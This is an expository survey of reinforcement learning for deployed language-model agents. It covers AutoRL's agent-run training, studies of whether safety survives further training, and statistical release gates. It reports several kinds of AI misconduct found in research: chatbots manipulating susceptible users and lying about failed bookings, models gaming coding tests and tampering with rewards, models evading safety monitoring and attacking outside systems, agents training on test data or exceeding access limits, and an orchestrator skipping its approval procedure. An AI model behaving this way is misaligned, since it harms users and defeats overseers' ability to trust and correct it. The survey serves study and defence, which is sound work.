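No one appears to have publicly documented a deployed team of language-model agents that all keep learning through RL. Moonshot and Zarov's team both trained before release, and Luo's team used tasks with checkable answers. Cursor and Lyft trained on live use, but their published methods do not train a team of agents.

Companies may be doing more than they publish. Zhang's survey, which runs to 4 May 2026, calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents in parallel, but by then neither company had disclosed whether it trains them to coordinate. A team can also organize itself without such training. Zarov and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic gave 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 only a way to exchange messages. The weights never changed, but on one kind of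 task about a dozen copies became sub-leaders.

The remedies also depend on one company controlling every agent. K2.6 introduced a preview of a feature for coordinating agents from different vendors. In such a team, a vendor could update its agent without telling the others, and nobody would be able to freeze the rest, test the new combination or roll back the whole team.

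## AutoRL: agents that run the training themselves

At Cursor, software ran most of the five-hour cycle, but people noticed that Composer was asking too many questions and changed its reward. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a system that gives this kind of work to agents. Keeta's parent company, Meituan, developed it with three universities. The system uses multiple agents to supervise the training of a separate model. These agents don't learn, so AutoRL avoids the problem of dividing credit among teammates.

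"Automated RL" can refer to three different jobs, and AutoRL does not take over all of them:

| Job | What AutoRL's agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a run alive | Detect crashes, restart from a checkpoint, change settings that cause crashes | Supply the computers and set the budget |
| Choose the training recipe | Change the reward, the training settings and the selection of examples | Write the starting recipe, supply the data, list the permitted changes |
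| Decide what counts as better | Correct the grader that rewards answers during training | Set the objective and the evaluation |

### Eight agents and one training run

All eight agents use the same language model, with different instructions and tools:

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Train Perceptor | Watches the size and stability of the weight updates |
| Rollout Perceptor | Reads the model's practice answers and checks whether the rewards make sense |
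| Eval Perceptor | Follows scores on a fixed evaluation |
| Efficiency Perceptor | Watches speed and looks for crashed or stalled jobs |
| Tuner | Proposes adjustments to existing settings |
| Innovator | Proposes new training mechanisms |
| Reviewer | Looks for bugs and for evidence against the other proposals |
| Orchestrator | Starts and stops training, and approves or rejects changes |

Some faults always trigger a discussion, such as an invalid number (NaN) or a set number of evaluations without a new best score. Other signs need interpretation. For example, if the model's answers become less varied, training may be collapsing or the model may be settling on good solutions.

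The Tuner, Innovator and Reviewer first diagnose the problem independently, using the same evidence. They then criticize each other's proposals and test them using little compute, for instance by running a new grader on stored answers. After at most five rounds, they vote on a recommendation, which can be to change nothing. In the main experiment, they proposed no change in 372 of their 504 initial submissions. The discussions produced 51 recommendations for new changes, of which the Orchestrator approved 28, deferred 21 and rejected two. Twenty changes reached the training run.

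In one discussion, these checks caught a bug. The agents wanted to stop penalizing answers that hit the length limit, but the new code could also remove the penalty for repetition. The Reviewer found the bug by tracing the code, and the Tuner fixed it before the change took effect. Tang and colleagues later replayed the code on invented cases, and the faulty version scored a repetitive answer 1.0 instead of 0.3.

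### How the agents change or stop a run

The changes agents are allowed to make depend on the task. In the experiments with small Qwen3 models, the agents could change the reward, the training loss and the data, but not the learning rate or the number of examples per update. In the coding experiment, they could also change the learning rate and numerical precision.

Some changes take effect at the next training step without stopping the run. For others, such as edits to the training code, the Orchestrator saves a checkpoint, stops the run, lets one of the agents that proposed the change edit the code, and resumes training. It then compares the results with those from before the change. If the problem persists or performance falls, it can undo the change, return to an earlier checkpoint or start another discussion.

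In the main experiment, the Orchestrator withdrew four of the 20 changes, all without returning to an earlier checkpoint. This saves training time, but the model keeps what it learned while the change was active. For example, removing a faulty reward after 20 steps would leave the effects of those steps in the weights. A supervisor therefore needs to know whether the agents only reversed a setting or also restored the weights.

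### Keeping a coding run alive for two weeks

The longest experiment trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite on software tasks for 14.7 days, initially using 224 graphics processors. Pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves on its first attempt, rose from 52.29% to a peak of 65.13%, then fell to 63.20% by the last evaluation. The "12.84%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the peak gain in percentage points, or about 25% in relative terms. The final gain was 10.91 points. There was no comparison run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agents' decisions rather than ordinary RL.

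The abstract also credits the system with 11 "runtime failure fixes". Seven of the failures were NaNs, three were stopped workers or communication faults, and one was a mismatch between number formats. In the researchers' log, seven of the 11 recoveries are plain restarts from a checkpoint. The agents directed the other four:

- They moved the training to a new job.
- They put tighter limits on how far one update could change the model.
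- They lowered the learning rate and increased numerical precision.
- They reversed part of that precision change, because it had caused the next crash.

Each recovery took between 37 minutes and almost five hours, and together they took about 14 hours, or 4% of the run. Three of the failures happened between midnight and 3 am local time, when an engineer might not have noticed them until morning. Automatic recovery is useful in such cases, even if it is only a restart.

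Tang and colleagues describe the supervision as unattended, but they don't report how often people checked the run or stepped in. We know only that people chose the model, data, objective, tools and budget. The Decoder reports that MiniMax, another developer, estimates its agent covers 30 to 50% of its RL team's workflow, and that researchers step in only for critical decisions.

### How well the agents improve a recipe

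The main experiment compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on 17,390 mathematics problems: a fixed GRPO recipe, OpenAI's Codex as a single supervising agent, and AutoRL. Codex and AutoRL both used GPT-6.1 Sol as the underlying model. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed recipe | Codex | AutoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 25.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
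| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 11.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 10.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 18.4 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 55.9 | 57.9 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 62.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 65.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Hard (coding) | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

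AutoRL came first on all nine, but the first four rows overstate its advantage. The Eval Perceptor followed scores on those same problems throughout training. Weighted by the number of problems, AutoRL's four results also combine to its highest score during the run, at step 180:

$$\frac{30(66.67 + 56.67 + 31.67) + 100(32.50)}{190} = 41.58$$

These rows therefore describe the checkpoint that scored best on the same problems used to report its performance, which favours lucky results. The peaks of the other two methods were calculated the same way, but AutoRL was evaluated every five steps and the fixed recipe only every ten, so AutoRL had twice as many chances of a lucky peak. At step 190, the last point of comparison, AutoRL led by 37.89% to 30.26%, a gap of 7.6 points, compared with 10.3 between the peaks.

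IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence because the agents did not monitor it. AutoRL still led the fixed recipe there by almost 10 points. Outside mathematics, the lead was between 1 and 2.5 points. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, AutoRL beat the fixed recipe on eight of nine benchmarks and tied on the other. The comparisons use one run per method for each model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

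Codex's model peaked at 32.11% on the monitored mathematics problems, slightly above the fixed recipe's 31.32%. But its MBPP score fell to about half of what it was before training.

AutoRL's success also depends on the model that runs its agents. With GLM-5.2 instead of GPT-6.1 Sol, peak accuracy fell from 41.58% to 32.89%, which is only three more correct answers out of 380 than Codex achieved with GPT-6.1 Sol.

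Most of the agents' useful work was fixing faults in the existing setup. Of their 131 proposals in the main experiment, 110 concerned the grader or the data, such as a wrong reference answer or a mismatch between multiple-choice options. Three proposed a new learning rule, but none was used in the training run. In a separate experiment, LongCat-Flash-Lite started with a crude grader and no penalty for drifting from the original model. AutoRL corrected the grader, added the penalty and raised accuracy from 65.53% to 73.16%, while the unchanged recipe ended at 56.05%. This is good evidence that agents can repair a poor recipe, but a competent engineer might have made the same repairs.

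None of these experiments included an engineer who adjusted the recipe during training, but *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar system with the best recipe its team had developed. On software tasks, the agent's recipe scored 38.16% and the team's 33.77% with the larger of two models. With the smaller model, the difference was not statistically significant. *Athanor* (2026) gives agents a wider choice of data and algorithms. Four agents trained a raw version of Qwen3-4B to match its developer's finished version in 104 hours.

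### When repairing the reward changes the goal

In all these systems, people still decide what counts as a better model. The same is true of Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude chose methods and data and trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations. Anthropic had chosen the failures and the benchmarks that measured them.

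AutoRL's evaluation is fixed, but its agents can edit the grader that produces rewards during training. Editing the grader is mostly a technical job in mathematics, where a disputed answer is either right or wrong, but in customer service it can change the goal. Suppose the online shop's reward adds a point for a thumbs-up and subtracts a point for a refund that breaks business rules. If the average reward stops rising, an agent might decide that the deduction penalizes good replies and reduce it. The average would rise again, and the model would learn to give improper refunds. A person could see the problem at once in the edited reward, but might need many test conversations to find it in the finished model.

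### What a supervisor has to check

When agents can edit the training process, the supervisor has to check the objective, the evaluation data and the agents' permissions as well as test the finished model. Checking the objective means reading every change to the reward and to the selection of training examples. The selection matters because a model can lose an ability if the examples that teach it disappear. In the two-week coding run, the pool of tasks shrank from more than 700 to 271.

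Evaluation data needs protection because agents often exploit its flaws. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. AutoRL's agents see overall scores and filtered failure reports, but not the evaluation questions. That makes direct copying harder, but agents that keep changes when a score rises can still end up fitting the recipe to those questions. The supervisor needs a second test set whose results the agents never see.

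Permissions matter because agents may go beyond what a task requires. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were free to decide how to train a model sometimes trained on test data, submitted a ready-made model or broke access limits. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported controlled experiments in which agents doing routine maintenance retrained their own models, with harmful effects. Written instructions are weak protection against this, so software should block access to anything the agents have no reason to change.

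AutoRL enforces some limits in this way. Only the Orchestrator can authorize changes to a live run, and a software check rejects any instant update that changes files other than the permitted one. But the Orchestrator uses the same language model as the agents whose proposals it reviews, so it may make the same mistakes. It has also made two exceptions to the procedure, one of them for the change to the length penalty. In both cases, missing records prevented a recommendation from being formally completed, and the Orchestrator reviewed the change itself and went ahead. Neither exception appears to have caused harm, but a person should have to approve any departure from the procedure.

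Chen, Shi and colleagues keep a person at both of these points. Their agent drafts each training run for a person to approve before launch, then recommends a version for a person to confirm. Approval still depends on good evidence. One of their models scored 48.80% by finding the solutions in the project's version history, and its true score was 31.04%. The agent's audit caught this, but a person who saw only the score could have approved the model.

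People also need their own way to stop a run. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted some RL after agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet. AutoRL's Perceptors look for problems that slow or spoil training, so a run that harms outsiders could look healthy on all their measures.

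### What a live product would need

AutoRL's models trained on fixed sets of problems with reference answers or automatic tests, and no checkpoint went to users during the experiments. To use AutoRL for the refund agent, the shop would first need a reliable way to derive rewards from real conversations and rules on which personal data could be used in training. Even then, the agents might change the training recipe several times before the shop could see what one improper refund had cost.

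The shop would also need a release gate that the training agents could not edit. CARE's frozen tests and human approval could be a model for it. The approver would need a list of every change made since the last release, which would grow by one change about every 14 training steps at the pace of the main experiment. If a fault reached customers, staff would have to restore the earlier model, then find and undo the change that caused the fault. Otherwise, the next checkpoint could have the same fault.

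AutoRL also assumes that its evaluation stays the same throughout a run. The shop's refund rules will change, so a person would have to update the tests and pause training until the reward matched the new rules.

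## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives further training

Further training can raise a model's scores while making it less safe. To find out when this happens, researchers train a safety-trained model further for another purpose and compare its behaviour before and after. In some experiments the model learned to deceive people within a few rounds of training, while in others it kept most of its safe behaviour.

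### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings some months before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that behaved well in nearly all their tests at the start. Language models also played the users. In each round the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated replies more likely. What the chatbot learned depended on the setting:

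- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
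- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions.

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models learned similar habits, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Most people in therapy don't reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when the share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training reinforces this behaviour because each group gets the replies it rates highly. The behaviour is also hard to detect, because someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing none with a susceptible user.

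Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed public safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The filter helped in several settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

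No real users took part, and the researchers call one of their settings, in which users feel good after following harmful advice, unrealistic. Still, the result that matters most for a live product requires only that a few users reward the wrong thing and differ from the others in some way the model can detect, so it does not depend on the average user being realistic.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

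In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. This happened even though software scored the coding work and there was no user to manipulate. The models learned about the cheats either from their instructions or from invented documents added to their training data, and RL then reinforced the cheating. One cheat ends the program early with a signal that means success, so the coding tests appear to pass.

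Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses one interpretation, that narrow training changes the character the model adopts as an assistant. A model that keeps cheating when it should not may start to behave generally as a cheating assistant would.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders can't examine Anthropic's models or training tasks. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known loopholes, then ran six tests for misconduct. The table shows some of the runs with the most misconduct.

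| Model | Source of information about cheats | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |

The averages depend heavily on one test, framing a colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first row. Olmo 7B also drifted somewhat towards misconduct when the researchers trained it in the same way with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain all of its score. The evidence is clearer for Olmo 32B, whose misconduct rose significantly above that of its comparison model. The GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from documents alone. The larger one learned to cheat when it received both documents and instructions, but its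 misconduct score fell.

The replication therefore confirms that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not that it usually does. It also doesn't measure how often models find loopholes by themselves, because the researchers told the models about the cheats. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless their prompts told them to look for cheats. Composer found ways around its reward in live use, so a loophole doesn't have to be planted, but whether a model finds one depends on the model and the task.

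#### A larger model that pursues the score

Anthropic has since run the experiment on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing one of its targets as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

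The misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no harmful way to score higher, the model appeared to behave well. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They conclude that it pursued reward on the current task by any available means, and one of them adds that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem.

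Qi and colleagues consider the model a plausible approximation of what Anthropic's normal training could produce without its work to prevent cheating. The model therefore provides evidence about training that neglects this work, but little about how often a carefully monitored run goes wrong. However, OpenAI reports a related sign in several other frontier models, whose training checkpoints reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. Such reasoning is not misconduct, but it could help a model find behaviour that earns a high grade without being what anyone wants.

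### Repairs that leave a trigger

After a model has learned to cheat, a developer could train it on examples of good behaviour. Anthropic tried this in the 2025 experiment, using ordinary training on human preferences. The model still misbehaved, but only in some contexts.

Dubiński and colleagues examined this pattern more closely by training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which normally causes wider misconduct, and also training it on safe conversations. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question once in its ordinary form and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

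| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary form | Harmful answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% safe conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% safe conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 safe conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in safe data left most of the problem in place, but ordinary questions no longer revealed it. Training on safe data afterwards worked far better, although the remaining rate was still about ten times higher with the code format than without it. The experiment was not designed to compare the two methods, so it doesn't show that training in sequence is always better.

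#### Giving permission to cheat

In another method, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating on these tasks is allowed, then removes this permission before release. The model may still learn the cheat, but because it is following instructions when it cheats, training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character as well. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, this substantially reduced the spread of misconduct.

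The open-model replication by Golechha and colleagues doesn't confirm the benefit of inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo 7B under six versions of the instructions, and it learned to cheat under all of them. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring came from runs with inoculation prompts. The researchers consider these results unclear, and they did only one training run per version.

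Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission can become a trigger for harmful behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to do so, and then asked it unrelated questions. When the instruction was present, about 22% of its answers were harmful if it had been trained on another model's false answers, and about 12% if it had been trained on its own. RL also trains a model on its own answers, so the lower figure may be the better guide to RL, although this experiment used imitation instead. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

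Inoculation can still be worthwhile, since it often prevents misconduct under ordinary prompts. But a developer who uses it has to test the model with the training instruction restored to the prompt, and with similar wording that a customer might use.

### When safety training lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that most safe behaviour survived further training. Plaut had expected the training to destroy it, as had happened in many earlier studies of chatbots. The experiment used four small open models as agents in 144 simulated tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but didn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked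 the user for the dose.

Plaut collected attempts at the tasks from 27 models and scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut then used DPO to train the four agents to prefer the higher-scoring attempts, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Half the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing. The final agents were always judged by a different model from the one whose scores were used to train them.

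The measure of how much safety survived was

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose these are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34 on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3. Persistence is then $0.84/1.0$, or 84%, which is the average that Plaut found. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and values above 100% are probably noise. In the opposite order, safety training erased nearly all the gains from earlier helpfulness training.

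The safe behaviour that survived came from training that Plaut had just added, on the same kind of task. The models' original safety training had not prepared them for these tasks, and they scored only 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer's general safety training will survive a company's updates. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much, whatever training came before it.

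The experiment included only one round of helpfulness training, whereas a deployed agent may go through hundreds of updates. If each round kept 84% of the remaining gain, only 42% would be left after five rounds. Nobody knows whether losses would compound in this way.

### Changes in memory, tools and workflow

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools and workflow.

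The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that saved useful strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memories, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references and make an independent decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the particular strategies and how much from filling the context with advice on completing tasks.

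Another test closely resembles the online shop. A simulated service agent handled 100 rounds of customer requests and remembered how customers rated it. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Such a memory can affect the very next customer, although staff can find and delete it. The test covered only one simulated service, with ten questions at a time, so it shows how quickly the failure can happen but not how common it is.

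Software redesigned a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its scores, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and selected the best, often the most detailed. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing harmful code and the selector always picks that code over a refusal, the chance of a harmful result rises to $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Telling the selector to consider safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

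The tool tests had no earlier version for comparison, so they are better evidence of a weakness than of a decline. Agents that created a tool and later reused it acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most careful of six models rejected only 7.3% of the projects. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that model's rejection rate to 69.0%.

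Shao and colleagues tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they generated. All became less safe, even when the generated data contained nothing harmful. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing websites. A short round of safety training raised another model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

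### Why the results differ

Much depends on whether unsafe behaviour earns more reward than safe behaviour. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, show this mathematically for RL with a penalty on moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of such training multiplies the starting probability of each approach to a request by a weight $w = e^{g/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $g$ is the approach's chance of earning the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s$ is the chance that an approach is safe, it follows that

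$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is zero when safety and reward are unrelated, so safety stays the same. It is negative when unsafe approaches earn more.

In the refund example, promising a refund earned an average reward of 1 and checking the order earned 0.5. The table shows how often the agent would check the order after ideal training if it initially did so in half its conversations.

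| Which approach earns more | Strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) | Medium ($\beta = 0.5$) | Weak ($\beta = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising (1 against 0.5) | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checking (1 against 0.5) | 62% | 73% | 88% |

The first row resembles training on thumbs-up ratings, and the last resembles training on a reward from a program that enforces the business rules. The columns show that the extent of training also matters, because a weaker penalty lets the same reward move the model further in whichever direction that reward pushes it.

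Cho and colleagues then tested Qwen 2.5 models trained by RL on mathematics or coding, where answers are right or wrong. The models stayed as safe or became safer on five sets of harmful requests. Plaut's training data was also close to the middle row, because its safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated. The experiment on user ratings was designed to give harmful replies higher rewards.

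| Experiment | Did harmful behaviour earn more? | How far training went | Safety data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Carroll and colleagues | Yes | Until ratings stopped rising | Up to 75% of the mix in some runs | Manipulation, which the safety data barely reduced |
| Golechha and colleagues | Cheating did, other misconduct didn't | Until cheating peaked | None during RL | Other misconduct in some models |
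| Cho and colleagues | No clear link | Stopped early | None during RL | Safety kept |
| Plaut | Little link in the data | One round | Before helpfulness training | 84% of the safety gain kept |
| Shao and colleagues, self-generated coding tasks | No harmful content | 200 steps | Afterwards, in one test | Gradual decline |

The formula doesn't explain every row. It treats each request separately, but habits can spread from one kind of request to another, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did. In the Olmo experiments, no reward favoured framing a colleague. Shao's team also found that safety declined after training on coding tasks that software can check, using models from the same Qwen 2.5 family as Cho's team. The two teams used different training methods and tests, and neither identified which difference mattered. A reward that favours neither safe nor unsafe behaviour is therefore a good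 sign, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe.

Safety data helps least when the reward still favours the unsafe behaviour. Susceptible users kept rewarding bad advice no matter how many safe examples the chatbot was trained on, and those examples did not resemble their conversations. For the shop, correcting the refund reward would probably help more than adding general safety data while training still rewards promises.

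### What carries over to live systems

These experiments show that the failures can occur, but not how often they would occur in a live, monitored product. Most of the training runs were short, the users were simulated, and the researchers often knew of the loopholes or had put them there. The researchers also let the failures develop, whereas a company can watch its agent and correct the reward, as Cursor did.

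Tests before release can miss serious problems in real models, as they did with ChatGPT's flattery. After its models took unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a task with no permitted solution. This is one case, so it doesn't validate the rates measured in laboratory experiments.

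The experiments also suggest what a release gate should include. The shop could repeat its safety tests in the formats and wording it used for training, because a fault may appear only in those. It could examine conversations with upset or dependent customers separately, since a random sample may contain few of them. It could also repeat the training run with the suspected loophole closed, to help distinguish the effect of cheating from ordinary drift. The gate would also need to cover changes to memory and workflow, because the simulated service agent went wrong without any change to its weights, so there was no new model to test.

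## Two proposals for testing updates: statistical guarantees and trajectory evaluation

A release gate with the right tests can still pass a worse model by luck. It can also pass many updates that each look harmless but gradually turn the agent into something its owners would never have approved. Statistical guarantees limit the chance of a lucky pass on a chosen measure. Trajectory evaluation checks for slow or unexpected change over many updates.

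### Releasing an update only when the evidence is strong

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe an RL method that proposes a new policy only if it very probably meets a minimum standard. The online shop could apply it to its refund agent like this:

1. The shop collects conversations handled by the current agent. It records how each one turned out and how likely the agent was to take each action.
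2. It reserves a fifth of the conversations for choosing a new version and the other four fifths for testing it.
3. Using the smaller part, it picks a single candidate.
4. Using the larger part, it estimates how well the candidate would have done.
5. It calculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious figure that the candidate's true performance will probably exceed. If the bound is at least as high as the current agent's average, the shop releases the candidate. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found" and the current agent stays.

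The split matters because a candidate chosen for doing well on certain conversations will look better on those than on others. Testing several candidates on the same data also raises the risk of passing a bad policy. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, testing two candidates can raise the chance of at least one such mistake to 10%.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because the candidate has never talked to a customer. The method reweights the old agent's conversations:

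$$\hat\rho_i = R_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome of conversation $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The product, taken over every action in the conversation, is the importance weight. Each factor is the candidate's probability of the action divided by the old agent's, so conversations count for more if the candidate is more likely than the old agent to produce them.

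Suppose each conversation involves one choice, and the outcome is 1 if the customer gets the correct refund decision:

| | Old agent does this | Candidate would do this | Weight | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the order first | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Promises the money at once | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |

The old agent is right 75% of the time. The estimate for the candidate is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$, or 84%. With 400 test conversations, a t-test gives a 95% lower bound of about 78%, so the shop releases the candidate. With only 100, the same estimate has a lower bound of about 72%, so the shop keeps the old agent.

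The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Future customers resemble past ones, and the shop's rules stay the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate otherwise, and mention that advertisers often retrain daily because their users change.
- The shop knows the probability of every action the old agent took.
- The old agent sometimes did what the candidate would do. If it never did, the estimate comes out too low.
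- For the t-test, the average of the weighted outcomes follows a bell curve. A more cautious version of the method avoids this assumption but needs more data.

In tests on a grid puzzle, a simulated car and a marketing task built from a large company's data, the method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, when the allowed rate was 5%. The cautious version needed 900 recorded attempts to improve the car's policy safely, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate policy.

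### Why importance weights fail for long text

A language model chooses text one token at a time, so the weight for a conversation includes a ratio for every token. Suppose the candidate is 1% more likely than the old model to choose each token in a 1,000-token conversation. The two models are almost the same, but the weight is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

If the candidate is 1% less likely to choose each token, the weight is about 0.00004. One extreme conversation can therefore decide the whole estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends tracking the effective sample size, which measures how many conversations really contribute:

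$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one conversation has a weight of 21,000 and 999 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.1.

Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but *VESPO* (2026) explains that the variance of the weights still grows exponentially with the length of the text. If the ratios vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 10%, the variance after 1,000 tokens is $(1 + 0.1^2)^{1000} - 1$, which is again about 21,000. It would then take roughly 21,000 old conversations to learn as much about the candidate as from one new conversation.

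PPO's clipped ratios avoid these huge products because each covers only one token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that such a ratio corrects for what the new model would choose at that point in a conversation, but not for how likely it was to reach that point. Training can still work with some error of this kind, but a guarantee holds only if the error makes the estimate too low. Thomas and colleagues' cautious version caps the largest weighted outcomes. Outcomes are never negative, so a cap can only lower the estimate, and the bound remains valid. For long text, the bound would usually be too low to approve any update.

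#### Having the candidate write new answers

A company does not need importance weights if the candidate itself answers a reserved set of requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) tests three small language models this way. A separate "cost model", trained on human judgements, scores each answer for harm. The candidate passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm is below a set limit.

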